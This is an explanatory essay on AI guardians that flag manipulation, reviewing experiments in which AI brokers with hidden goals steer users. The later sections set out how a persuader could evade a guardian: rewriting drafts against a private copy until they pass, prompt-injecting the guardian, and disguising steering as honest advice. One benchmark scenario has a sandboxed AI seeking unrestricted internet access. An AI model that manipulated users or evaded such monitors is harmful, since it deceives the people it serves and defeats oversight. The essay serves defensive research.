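# Persuaders that adapt to a known guardian: how AI manipulation detectors are evaded, attacked and defended

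## What a guardian is and what it means to adapt to one

An AI guardian is an assistant that reads the messages other parties send to a user and warns the user when they look like manipulation. Phone makers and messaging companies already ship simple guardians that watch for scams, and researchers have built more general ones that advise a person throughout a conversation. The easiest way to measure a guardian is to test it on a persuader who writes as if only the user will read the messages. A persuader who knows about the guardian has a reason to write differently, so how much protection remains has to be measured separately.

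### The customer, the broker and the guardian

Suppose a customer with money to invest is discussing three funds with an AI broker. The funds differ in their chances of paying off and in the fee the broker earns, and one combines a high fee with a worse expected return. The broker's operator has given it the hidden goal of selling that fund. A second AI system, the customer's guardian, reads the conversation as it happens and can send the customer a private note. The customer then picks a fund.

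The case is one of four scenarios from an experiment with human participants in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026). The guardian, called a warden, is an ordinary large language model with a suitable prompt. It sees every message between the broker and the customer, but not the broker's private reasoning. After each message from the broker, it either advises the customer or stays silent. It cannot block anything, so its warnings help only if the customer heeds them.

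The broker here is the *persuader*, a party, human or AI, that tries to move the user towards a goal of its own. Having such a goal does not make a persuader dishonest, since even an honest broker wants a sale.

### Guardians in use and guardians on paper

In March 2025, Google launched Scam Detection for text messages and expanded its trial of a version for phone calls. Google's launch post, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, describes the target as conversational scams, which begin innocently and turn harmful later, so filtering before the conversation starts does little to stop them. The analysis runs on the phone. By February 2026, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, the message version had reached more than 20 countries and the call version had come to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. On some newer phones, a more capable model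 also looks for romance scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship before proposing a fraudulent investment.

Meta has similar features. In March 2026, it was extending a Messenger feature to more countries. The feature warns users about suspicious chats with new contacts and offers an AI review of recent messages (Meta, 2026). In August, Meta began a limited beta test of Scam Alert for WhatsApp, an optional feature that uses a small model on the phone to classify messages from people outside the user's contacts (Meta, 2026).

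These products look for fraud, mostly by strangers. They aren't meant to catch a legal but overpriced fund sold by a broker the customer has known for years. Two proposals go further. *Design Sketches* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes five "angels-on-the-shoulder". One of them, the "guardian angel", works across a person's mail, chat, documents and phone and intervenes gradually, escalating from a faint visual cue to a gentle question to an explicit warning. It mainly guards people against their own impulses, such as sending an angry email, but with that much access it could also check incoming messages for manipulation.

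In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes a more personal guardian, a language model that trains continually on one person's writing and decisions until it emulates that person's values. One of its jobs is to screen all incoming messages. Gwern says designers should plan for a cost above $1,000 a month. He rates his confidence in the idea as "possible" and knows of no company that offers an acceptable version.

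### What counts as manipulation

Brokers persuade customers as part of their job, so a guardian that warned of every attempt to influence the customer would be warning almost constantly. It needs a narrower target. Wachowiak and colleagues take theirs from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. *Rational persuasion* moves people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, as when a broker understates the fee. A broker who plays on the customer's fear of being left behind may be manipulating them without saying anything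 false.

The distinction depends on how the influence works, not on its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Conversely, a manipulative broker can happen to sell a fund that makes money. This distinction suits a guardian, which must judge before the outcome is known, but it also means that the guardian must recognise how the influence works from the text alone.

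Rational persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves call the distinction "hard to sustain in practice" because real persuasion mixes the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. A broker's message might contain the correct fee, an accurate chart and an invented deadline, and the guardian still has to decide whether to warn. People who label such messages for a test will sometimes disagree, which makes every figure based on their labels less certain.

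### Two rates and a threshold

A simple way to model a guardian is to suppose that it turns each message or conversation *x* into a score *s*(*x*), which rises with the apparent likelihood of manipulation, and that it warns when the score reaches a *warning threshold* *t*. Two rates then describe its performance:

- *Detection rate*: the share of manipulative messages or conversations that the guardian flags, or P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | *x* is manipulative).
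- *False alarm rate*: the share of honest ones that it flags, or P(*s*(*x*) ≥ *t* | *x* is honest).

Lowering the threshold never reduces the detection rate or the false alarm rate. A guardian that always warns has a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

Honest conversations usually far outnumber manipulative ones, so even a low false alarm rate can make most of a guardian's warnings wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of a customer's 1,000 conversations involve manipulation, and that the guardian detects 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 manipulative conversations and about 50 of the 990 honest ones, so more than five in six warnings will be wrong. Forethought expects people to tolerate an always-on guardian only if it is highly reliable.

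The false alarm rate also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. If the rate is 1% per message and errors are independent, an honest broker who sends ten messages per conversation will set off at least one false alarm in about 10% of conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

Actual guardians set their thresholds in different ways. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the call feature gives an alert when the likelihood of a scam is high. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden has no numerical cut-off; its model outputs nothing, a medium-risk note or a high-risk note. In the investment scenario, it sometimes misclassified an honest broker's emphasis on expected returns as steering.

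The detection rate depends on both the guardian and the persuader, because it is an average over the manipulative messages the persuader writes. A *static persuader* writes them without regard to the guardian. An *adaptive persuader* chooses them using what it knows or learns about the guardian. In the extreme case, it searches all messages with *s*(*x*) < *t* for the one most likely to sell the fund. The guardian passes every message in that region, so a 90% detection rate against static persuaders is little guide to how it performs against this one.

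A guardian can weaken a persuader even when it flags nothing, because the persuader has to keep its messages below the guardian's threshold. The strongest message below the threshold is at most as strong as the strongest message overall, and may be much weaker.

### How much the persuader knows

What an adaptive persuader can do depends on its knowledge, which comes in five steps:

1. **Nothing.** The broker writes as if the customer were alone. It can only be static.
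2. **That a guardian exists.** The broker can avoid whatever any watchful reader would object to, but it is guessing at what this reader objects to.
3. **Which guardian it is.** The name of a product leads to its documentation, to press reports and to other people's experience with it: which conversations it covers, what its makers trained it on, perhaps which model it runs.
4. **It can run a copy.** The broker's operator can try out drafts in private before the customer sees any of them. Sending messages to a guardian, or to a copy of it, to learn what it flags is called *probing*.
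5. **It can see the guardian's internals.** With the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), the operator can calculate which changes to a message would lower the score, where otherwise there is only trial and error.

A persuader can know about a guardian without adapting to it. A broker that has read the guardian's manual but writes the same pitch as before is still static. The third and fourth steps differ greatly in practice, because a persuader without a copy of the guardian has to probe the one protecting a real customer. For example, the sender cannot see WhatsApp's warning and can only watch how the recipient behaves, and each failed attempt may end the conversation.

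A designer has to decide which step to plan for. In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs answered the corresponding question for military ciphers. He held that a cipher system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, a rule now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. The mathematician Claude Shannon later also assumed that the enemy knows the system. Because a design that many people use will eventually leak and is slow and costly to replace, security should depend on something small and easy to change, such as a key.

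The premise holds for mass-market guardians, often because their makers publish the details. When Scam Detection is active on a call, everyone on the line hears a beep at the start and every few minutes afterwards, and Google's help page names the model that newer Pixel phones use, so any attentive caller can reach the third step. Anyone who buys such a phone has a working copy of the guardian, which meets most of the fourth step. For the fifth step, Meta says that it publishes the weights of its Scam Alert model so that independent researchers can verify that it looks only for scams. Meta also records every version in a public ledger and has designed the download so that nobody can send a special version to one user.

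These are good protections against a provider that might turn the feature into surveillance, but they also let a persuader study the model its target is running. Meta evidently expects some of this, since it plans to extend its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, to cover ways of systematically evading the model. A persuader also has much more reason to study a guardian that runs on millions of phones than one that runs on a single phone, because whatever gets past it once may get past it everywhere.

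The analogy with ciphers fails because an ordinary guardian has no obvious equivalent of a key, a small secret that would keep it strong even if everything else about it were public. An army whose cipher machine is captured can change the key and keep using the same type of machine. Gwern's proposal comes closest to having a key, because the broker cannot simply download a model trained on one customer's private correspondence. However, the prototype he plans starts from an off-the-shelf model, which the broker could study.

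### Adapting to the guardian and adapting to the person

A persuader can tailor every sentence to the person it is persuading without adapting to the guardian. El-Sayed and colleagues count tailoring to the person among the particular risks of conversational AI, which can adjust its strategy to the user's replies in real time. Wachowiak and colleagues tested one form of it by giving the adversarial AI, in some conversations, the participant's personality scores and answers about their experience with investing, programming and chatbots. This information made no significant difference to the AI's success, though they caution that the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

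In a live conversation, adapting to the guardian can be hard to distinguish from responding to the customer. Suppose the guardian privately points out the fee, and the customer then asks the broker why it is so high. The broker has now learned something about the guardian through the customer, even if it doesn't recognise the source. It has become adaptive if it infers that someone is advising the customer and changes its approach for that reason, but not if it merely answers the question.

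A harder case for the definition is a salesman who softens a letter to an elderly customer because he knows her daughter will read it. Gwern describes a similar arrangement, in which a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to handle phone scams screened everything through her daughter. Suppose the salesman cuts the line about the offer ending on Friday and tones down his promises. By the definition he is an adaptive persuader, since he would have sent a different letter without the daughter. That seems unfair if the changes only made the letter more honest.

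*Adaptation* means only that a persuader's messages depend on the guardian, and I think the definition should not imply wrongdoing. Suppose a salesman writes to a woman whose daughter checks his messages. If he drops a false deadline and inflated promises because of the daughter, she has protected her mother without objecting to a single line. If he removes only the phrases that would have caught her eye and keeps a projection that leaves out the fee, he has got past her. Both are adaptation, but only the second is *evasion*, which is manipulation that remains in the messages and that the guardian misses.

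The daughter raises no alarm about either the reformed salesman or the evasive one, so counting her warnings cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires looking at how the letter still affects the mother, or at what she decides. Wachowiak and colleagues use the decision as their main measure, counting how often people choose what the adversary wanted. The salesman might also have written the same words because the mother dislikes pushy people, so only a comparison of letters written with and without the daughter in mind would show whether he adapted to her.

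A broker can try to evade the guardian in three ways. It can *search*, rewriting a message until it scores below the threshold. It can *attack the guardian* with text meant for the AI reader, such as a prompt injection, which is placed in the material so that the system treats it as an instruction. Or it can give its manipulation a *benign appearance*, steering the customer with messages that an honest adviser might also send.

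## How well guardians do against a persuader that does not know of them

In the experiment behind the broker example, people without a guardian made the choice a manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time, compared with 30.4% for people with one. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the persuader general instructions that do not mention a guardian, so the result is evidence about static persuaders. Why the warnings worked determines how much of the protection would remain against a persuader that knows the guardian.

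### Four decisions with and without a guardian

Each of the 120 paid participants had four conversations with an AI, about choosing between two job candidates, setting folder permissions for a coding assistant, picking a strategy to present to a board, and investing in one of three funds. In two of the four, chosen at random, the AI was an honest agent with no hidden goal, which made it harder for participants to guess that an AI was manipulating them. Participants had the guardian in either all four conversations or none. The persuader ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the guardian on the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

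The guardian cut the persuader's success by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in file access and 38 in the board pitch. In hiring, it cut success by only 19 points, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10 on a one-sided test). Each scenario had only about 30 manipulative conversations with a guardian and 30 without, so chance could produce a gap of that size. Wachowiak and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the guardian being less effective at warning people in the hiring scenario.

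The guardian also raised false alarms in hiring. When an honest consultant raised doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference, the guardian described this as an attempt to overturn the decision. Raising doubts is a large part of comparing two candidates, so manipulation is harder to tell from honest advice here than when a coding assistant asks for someone's entire home directory.

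Averaged over the scenarios, participants with a guardian made the right choice 8.6 points less often than those without one when they talked to an honest agent. Not all of this drop was harmful. In the file scenario, people who turned down a justified request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board pitch, the guardian moved people towards the better option. Still, honest conversations are much more common than manipulative ones, so a small loss in each can add up to a large total loss.

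The 65.4% counts everyone who ended up with the persuader's option, including anyone who would have picked it without being persuaded. The 35-point difference between people with and without a guardian is more informative, because both groups include such people.

### Simulated users and guardians of different strength

Wachowiak and colleagues built COAX-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user, to test more combinations than they could with people. It has 14 scenarios. In one, a senior physician presses a hospital administrator to overrule a triage system in favour of a board member's spouse. In another, an AI confined to a sandbox asks its operator for unrestricted internet access. The main runs used seven model families, with the strongest model in each playing the persuader and the weakest playing the user.

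Persuaders succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a guardian and 12.3% with one. Honest agents lost 14.8 points. Results varied widely around both averages. Without a guardian, the persuader's success ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models.

An earlier pilot by ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study, found a similar effect. In 2,259 simulated observations over 11 scenarios, the persuader's success rate fell from about 51% to about 10%, a drop of about 80%. ERA describes this as a reduction of about 95%, which matches the reduction in the odds of success in its statistical model (an odds ratio of 0.053).

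Varying the strength of the guardians gave the result most relevant to their future. The weak guardian ran on the same model as the user, the strong one on the same model as the persuader, and the middle one on a model of intermediate strength.

| Guardian | Persuader's success | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | – |
| Weak | 13.5% | 21.2 points |
| Middle | 12.8% | 21.9 points |
| Strong | 10.8% | 23.9 points |

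The weak guardian achieved almost nine tenths of the strong guardian's reduction. The difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the middle guardian was not clearly different from either. Since the weak guardian is no more capable than the user it protects, most of the benefit must come from something other than greater ability. The same model may judge a conversation better when it only has to watch for manipulation than when it also has to take part in it.

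Another comparison tested the weakest guardian from each family on the same nine pairings of a strong persuader and an easily swayed user. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B, which has only about four billion parameters, struck the best balance between stopping persuaders and leaving honest agents alone.

These rankings come from simulated users, who followed the guardian's advice extremely closely when the persuader was manipulative, and more closely than people did in every shared scenario except investment. Noticing the manipulation is enough when the user acts on every warning, but a guardian must also convince a person who has started to like the broker, and a weak model might be worse at that. The experiment with people used only one guardian model, so it could not test whether the model's strength matters more with people than with simulated users.

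A single model was also a poor stand-in for people because it made much the same decision on every run. Averaging over several models helped, but many differences from people remained. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend COAX-Bench for comparing guardians, not for estimating how easily people can be manipulated.

### Why the warnings work

A guardian might help by telling the user something about the particular conversation, or by making the user more careful in general. In two further simulations, general caution helped simulated users and specific reasons helped more. The first replaced the guardian with a sceptical system prompt for the simulated user, which contained a list of signs such as urgency, flattery and pressure after a refusal, and an instruction to push back when it saw them. This worked about as well as some guardians but less well than several others. The second kept the guardian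 but replaced its explanations with a fixed notice of risk. The persuader's success was 23 points lower with the full explanations than with the notice.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with people. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them in ten of its 28 turns. The guardian was an animated dog beside the chat window. For one group, it barked when it detected manipulation, named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the chatbot's last message. Participants could dismiss the warning and carry on.

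Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without help and 53.7% with live warnings. One hotel the chatbot pushed was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the unaided participants chose it, compared with 13% of those with live warnings.

Two other groups got no live warnings but read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one of these groups also drafted an example of a manipulative message. The briefing is the closest human counterpart of the sceptical prompt. Both groups followed about 60% of the recommendations, and the difference from the unaided group fell just short of significance (p = 0.073 after correction). A fourth group had to write a reply to each warning before continuing, which added no detectable benefit. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

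Participants in every group could flag messages they thought were manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The live warnings changed what people chose without making them any more likely to flag messages. Evaluating this guardian by asking users whether they noticed manipulation would therefore have missed its effect on their choices.

A guardian's warnings are limited by how well it detects manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings without relying on a detector. Before each reply, a manipulative chatbot planned which tactic to use and which hidden incentive to serve, and the interface built its warning labels from that plan. The 488 participants asked the chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. On a 100-point scale, their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the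 labels and 3.3 points with them, a 78% reduction.

This shows how much warnings can do when the guardian can see the persuader's plan, but a guardian watching someone else's AI broker can see only the text of the conversation.

### What a guardian can detect from the text

Smith and colleagues also tried to produce their labels from the text alone. Two of them and a language model labelled the same 100 chatbot replies. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people's agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, depending on what they were labelling. The model's agreement with the people was between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers dropped the idea and call a reliable classifier of this kind an open problem.

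In *AI Watchdog* a language model did much better. In the group that saw live warnings they could dismiss, it caught about 87% of the scripted manipulations and gave warnings on about 23% of the other turns. Nearly one warning in three therefore came at a turn where the script called for no manipulation. The chatbot did not always follow the script, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the supposedly neutral turns they checked, so most of those warnings were probably false alarms. Despite these errors, the warnings still changed people's choices.

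The models in the two studies had different tasks. Naming one of 17 tactics and a hidden incentive is harder than sorting messages into five categories or deciding whether to warn at all, so the poor agreement in DISARM doesn't translate into a detection rate. The studies also differed in how blatant the manipulation was. Poonsiriwong and colleagues instructed their chatbot to manipulate blatantly, for example by claiming to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues deliberately made their manipulation subtler, because participants in an early trial had recognised it without help. A guardian's measured performance depends heavily on how blatant the test material is, and an adaptive persuader can choose how blatant to be.

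How well a guardian does also depends on its warning threshold. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested a method called *intent-aware prompting*, in which a language model first summarises what each speaker is trying to achieve and then judges whether there is manipulation. The test used roughly 1,000 simulated conversations for each of eight kinds of decision, from choosing lunch to reporting misconduct at work. In about a fifth of the conversations, the assistant was steering the user against the user's own goals.

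When the detector had to answer yes or no, it caught 27% of the manipulative assistants and falsely accused 0.2% of the honest ones. The researchers then asked it for a score from 0 to 10 and counted any score at or above a threshold as manipulation. With a threshold of 2, which worked best on their data, it caught 80% and falsely accused 2%. These rates come from adding up their results over all eight kinds of decision. In ethical dilemmas, the false alarm rate rose to 7%.

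So the model had often detected signs of manipulation that were too weak for a "yes". This is encouraging if the signs are hard to remove, but less so if a persuader can tone them down, because a manipulative message that scores 3 needs only a slightly lower score to pass.

### What the persuader knew

The general persuader prompt in the appendix of Wachowiak and colleagues' paper is a few lines long. It instructs the model to persuade the other party, sound natural and keep its messages short, and notes that the model may have material about the person. It does not mention a guardian. However, each persuader also had a hidden goal specific to its scenario, and the appendix only summarises the scenarios, so it remains possible that some persuaders' instructions mentioned an observer.

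However, the persuader never saw the guardian's advice, and none of the reported comparisons varies what the persuader knew about the guardian. The researchers' plans include specialised guardians and larger user studies, but not a persuader that knows about the guardian.

A persuader can sometimes infer from a user's behavior that a guardian is present. In the simulations, the researchers removed the most direct clue by telling the user never to mention the guardian's advice. Real people reveal more, though perhaps not much more. In the DISARM experiment, participants who saw the labels challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6% of their messages. Far more often, they disputed its claims or carried on with the conversation. When a user disputes its claims, a chatbot cannot easily tell whether the user has been advised or is just stubborn.

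None of the comparison studies tested a persuader that adapts to a guardian. In *AI Watchdog*, the researchers fixed the type and timing of every manipulation in advance. Pi and colleagues ran their detector on finished conversations, so the persuader could not react to it. Smith and colleagues instructed their chatbot to back off when the participant resisted, so it adapted only to the user.

ERA makes a stronger claim for its pilot, that protection "doesn't depend on attack sophistication". It bases this on the guardian working equally well whether or not the persuader had a psychological dossier on the target. But a dossier on the target contains nothing about what the guardian looks for, so this comparison is little evidence of how well the guardian would do against a persuader that has studied it.

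### From persuaders that do not know to persuaders that do

It is tempting to reason that weak guardians protect people now, so weak guardians will also protect them from persuaders that know the guardian. Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Weak guardians greatly reduce the success of persuaders that write without regard to them.
2. They do this by finding signs of manipulation in the text and explaining them to the user.
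3. A persuader that knows the guardian cannot remove those signs without losing most of its power to persuade.

The evidence on static persuaders is good. The simulations cover many models, and their results match those of the experiment with people for the one guardian it used, which was weaker than the persuader.

The bare-notice simulation gives some support to the claim about how guardians work, but nobody has repeated that test with people. If the claim is partly wrong, the guardian may be harder to evade. Some of the benefit might come from its presence, which could make people more careful whatever it says, and a persuader cannot remove that caution by editing its messages. The results for the briefings and the sceptical prompt suggest that general caution accounts for some of the benefit. Such caution would also make people warier of honest agents.

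The only premise without evidence is that a persuader cannot remove the signs without losing much of its persuasive power. None of the experiments measured how much power would be left. Wachowiak and colleagues told their guardian to intervene on such things as false urgency, impersonated authority, guilt and growing pressure after resistance, and to stay silent when its concerns were speculative. The model behind the guardian is available to anyone, and they have published the prompt, which a persuader could read to learn what the guardian objects to.

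The same gap can be put in symbols. Let *V*(*m*, *g*) be the persuader's success rate when it uses strategy *m* and guardian *g* is watching, and let *m*₀ be the way the models wrote in the simulations. The weak-guardian result is then *V*(*m*₀, weak) = 13.5%. A persuader that knows the guardian can choose *m* to suit it, and it can always fall back on *m*₀, so

max over *m* of *V*(*m*, weak) ≥ *V*(*m*₀, weak) = 13.5%.

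The measured 13.5% is therefore a lower bound on the best that such a persuader could do in the same setting. The data give no upper bound. Even the 34.7% measured without a guardian is not one, because *m*₀ may not be the best strategy against an unprotected user either. In practice, a model that learns of a guardian might become too cautious and do worse than 13.5%, but that would be the persuader's mistake, and a designer could not count on it.

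One result suggests that subtlety need not make persuaders less successful. Pi and colleagues let some of their persuaders plan a strategy before talking to the user. Planning lowered the manipulation scores in every kind of decision and made the persuaders more successful. After a single recommendation, simulated users accepted the advice of 15% of planning persuaders and 2% of the others. After one more exchange, the figures were 36% and 6%.

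The persuaders without a plan tended to contradict the user's stated goal outright, which put the user off and made the manipulation easy to detect. Those with a plan agreed with the user at first and then gradually reframed the decision. This made them more persuasive and, as a side effect, harder to detect.

This is suggestive evidence from simulated users and two models now well behind the frontier, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The persuader also started out succeeding only 2% of the time. It was so clumsy that almost any change might have made it both more persuasive and harder to detect, but a persuader that already writes well may have to give up some persuasiveness to go unnoticed.

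## Rewriting a message until the guardian lets it pass

When the guardian flags a message, the broker can revise it and try again until a version passes. Evasion then becomes a search. The broker needs only a supply of different versions, which a language model can write at almost no cost, and a way to learn whether each one passed. Knowing why the guardian flagged a version would speed up the search but isn't necessary.

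### The chance that one of many rewrites passes

Suppose each rewrite passes with probability *p*, whatever happened to the others. One rewrite fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so *n* rewrites all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

P(at least one of *n* rewrites passes) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A guardian that catches 95% of manipulative messages misses *p* = 5% of them. The probability that at least one message gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% after 20 tries and 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95% after 60.

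A better guardian slows this search without stopping it. If the guardian caught 99% of messages, the broker would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of getting one through, five times as many as before. That matters a great deal if each try takes much effort or money, but a language model can write 300 drafts of a short paragraph with little of either.

### Goals that rewriting cannot disguise

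The formula assumes that every goal is equally easy to disguise, which is unlikely. A coding assistant trying to get access to someone's whole home directory has to ask for it at some point, however it words the request, but a consultant who favours the weaker candidate can hide this by choosing which true facts to mention.

Suppose each rewrite has a 10% chance of passing for half of all goals and no chance for the other half. The first try still passes 5% of the time on average, but the broker's chance of succeeding within *n* tries is ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which never exceeds 50%. The table compares this guardian with two others that also catch 95% of first tries.

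| Tries | Every goal passes at 5% | Goals spread evenly from 0% to 10% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 58% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 84% | 49.9% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 95% | just under 50% |

A test that sends one message per goal would measure the same detection rate for all three guardians, even though one keeps blocking half of the goals no matter how many times the persuader tries, and another blocks almost none after 60 tries.

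Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, in general, if *s* is the average success rate of a single attempt at a problem, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is at most 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The chance equals this bound only when the attempts are independent. When problems differ in difficulty, the hard ones make up a growing proportion of the remaining failures, and success levels off at the share of problems that can be solved at all.

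Real attacks show the same effect. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests usually fell much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny success rates. The exception was a small Llama model that complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no hard cases to slow the average down. First-try success rates can also rank attacks in the wrong order. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which the method that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth.

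Rewrites of a single message also tend to fail together. If every version contains the same invented deadline, the guardian may flag them all for the same reason. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that in safety tests, prompts from one template or family of paraphrases carry less information than their number suggests. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, any number of rewrites for one goal in the half-and-half case tells a tester no more about the average pass rate than 19 independent messages would. Someone testing a guardian therefore needs many different goals as well as many rewrites of each.

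The formula assumes that the broker tries versions blindly. A broker that learns from its failures can succeed more often. Suppose its first five versions each have a 5% chance of passing, after which it works out which sentence the guardian was flagging and each later version has a 50% chance. The probability that at least one of ten versions passes is then 98%, compared with 40% for ten blind tries.

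### What spam filters taught about guided search

Researchers first studied this kind of guided search on email. Earlier work had assumed that a spammer knows the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed instead that the spammer can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks, and asked how many it needs. They gave the spammer a *cost function*, which measures how much worse a message serves the spammer than the ideal sales pitch. The *minimal adversarial cost* is the lowest cost of any message that passes. In symbols, if *c*(*x*) is 1 when the filter blocks message *x* and 0 when it doesn't, and *a*(*x*) is the message's cost, then

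minimal adversarial cost = min of *a*(*x*) over all *x* with *c*(*x*) = 0.

Their main results concern linear filters, which give each feature of a message a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total is above a threshold. When features can take any numerical value and the size of an edit is a weighted sum of the changes, the spammer can get as close as it likes to the smallest edit that passes the filter. The number of queries this takes grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. When features are either present or absent, as words are, and every change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

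The spammer doesn't need to understand the filter to rewrite a message until it passes. When each feature is either present or absent, even deciding whether a particular feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Evasion is easier because the spammer has to find only one message that works.

Some filters do resist this kind of rewriting. Lowd and Meek describe one that passes only two possible messages, so a spammer who knows the worse of the two can find the better one only by luck or by an exponentially long search. But a guardian like that would be unusable, because it would also flag nearly every honest message.

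They tested the theory on two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though some of those errors came from inconsistent labels. Between 16% and 28% of the simulated spammer's runs never got started, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the verdict in a usable way. In more than half of the remaining runs, the spammer found a disguise that changed at most 17% more words than necessary, and in the worst case it changed 50% more. The median run needed between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use.

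A companion paper shows what the queries are worth. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many innocuous words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Without any feedback, random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and feedback reduced the number further:

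| Feedback | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| Some | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Much | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Against ordinary spam, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes at the same false alarm rate. But it did worse than naive Bayes against a spammer who could query it, because it gave some words very large weights, and a spammer who found those words needed only a few of them to get a message through. Similarly, a guardian that ranks above another against static persuaders could rank below it against persuaders that adapt.

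Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. This works only if the filter learns faster than spammers can find new words, a condition that Lowd and Meek assumed but did not test.

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the results to more complicated filters and showed that the number of queries a spammer needs depends on the cost function. They treat a message as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and assume that either the blocked or the passing messages form a *convex* set, one that contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the spammer can always find a passing message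 with close to the minimum cost using polynomially many queries. If the cost is ordinary straight-line distance and the blocked set is convex, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features.

The difference is large even for a small problem. Suppose a filter uses 20 features and the messages it blocks form a convex set. A spammer wants to get a message through with a change at most 10% larger than the smallest that would work, and initially knows that minimum only to within a factor of 1,000. By their formulas, 280 queries are enough if the size of a change is the sum of the changes to each feature, but the worst case takes at least 7 million if it is the straight-line distance.

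These results rest on strong assumptions: the filter is fixed and always gives the same answer to the same message, and the spammer knows the features and the cost of each change and can query freely. Nelson and colleagues also ignore any need for the spammer to hide what it is doing. They warn that a real spammer may see verdicts only partly or with errors, and has to turn a promising point in the feature space back into a real email. A language model removes much of that last difficulty because it writes complete messages. But nobody has shown that a guardian built on a language model has boundaries as simple as those in the theorems. Neither the 280 nor the 7 million is therefore an estimate for such a guardian, and direct tests of adaptive attacks on language-model defences are better evidence.

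### Searching on a copy and searching on a customer

The consequences of a failed try depend on where the broker makes it. On a private copy of the guardian, failed tries use only computing time. The broker can discard 59 versions that the copy flagged and send the customer the sixtieth, so the real guardian checks only that one. The broker's operator can even use the copy to train its model to write passing messages without a new search each time.

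In live contact, the guardian sees every try. If the first alarm ends the conversation, the broker gets only one try, and its chance of success stays at 5% however many versions it could have written. Customers don't always leave after a warning, though. Let *c* be the probability that an alarm ends the conversation, and let *V* be the broker's chance of eventually getting a message past the guardian. Either the next message passes, or it fails, the customer stays and the broker is back where it started:

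*V* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*V*, so *V* = *p* / (*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)).

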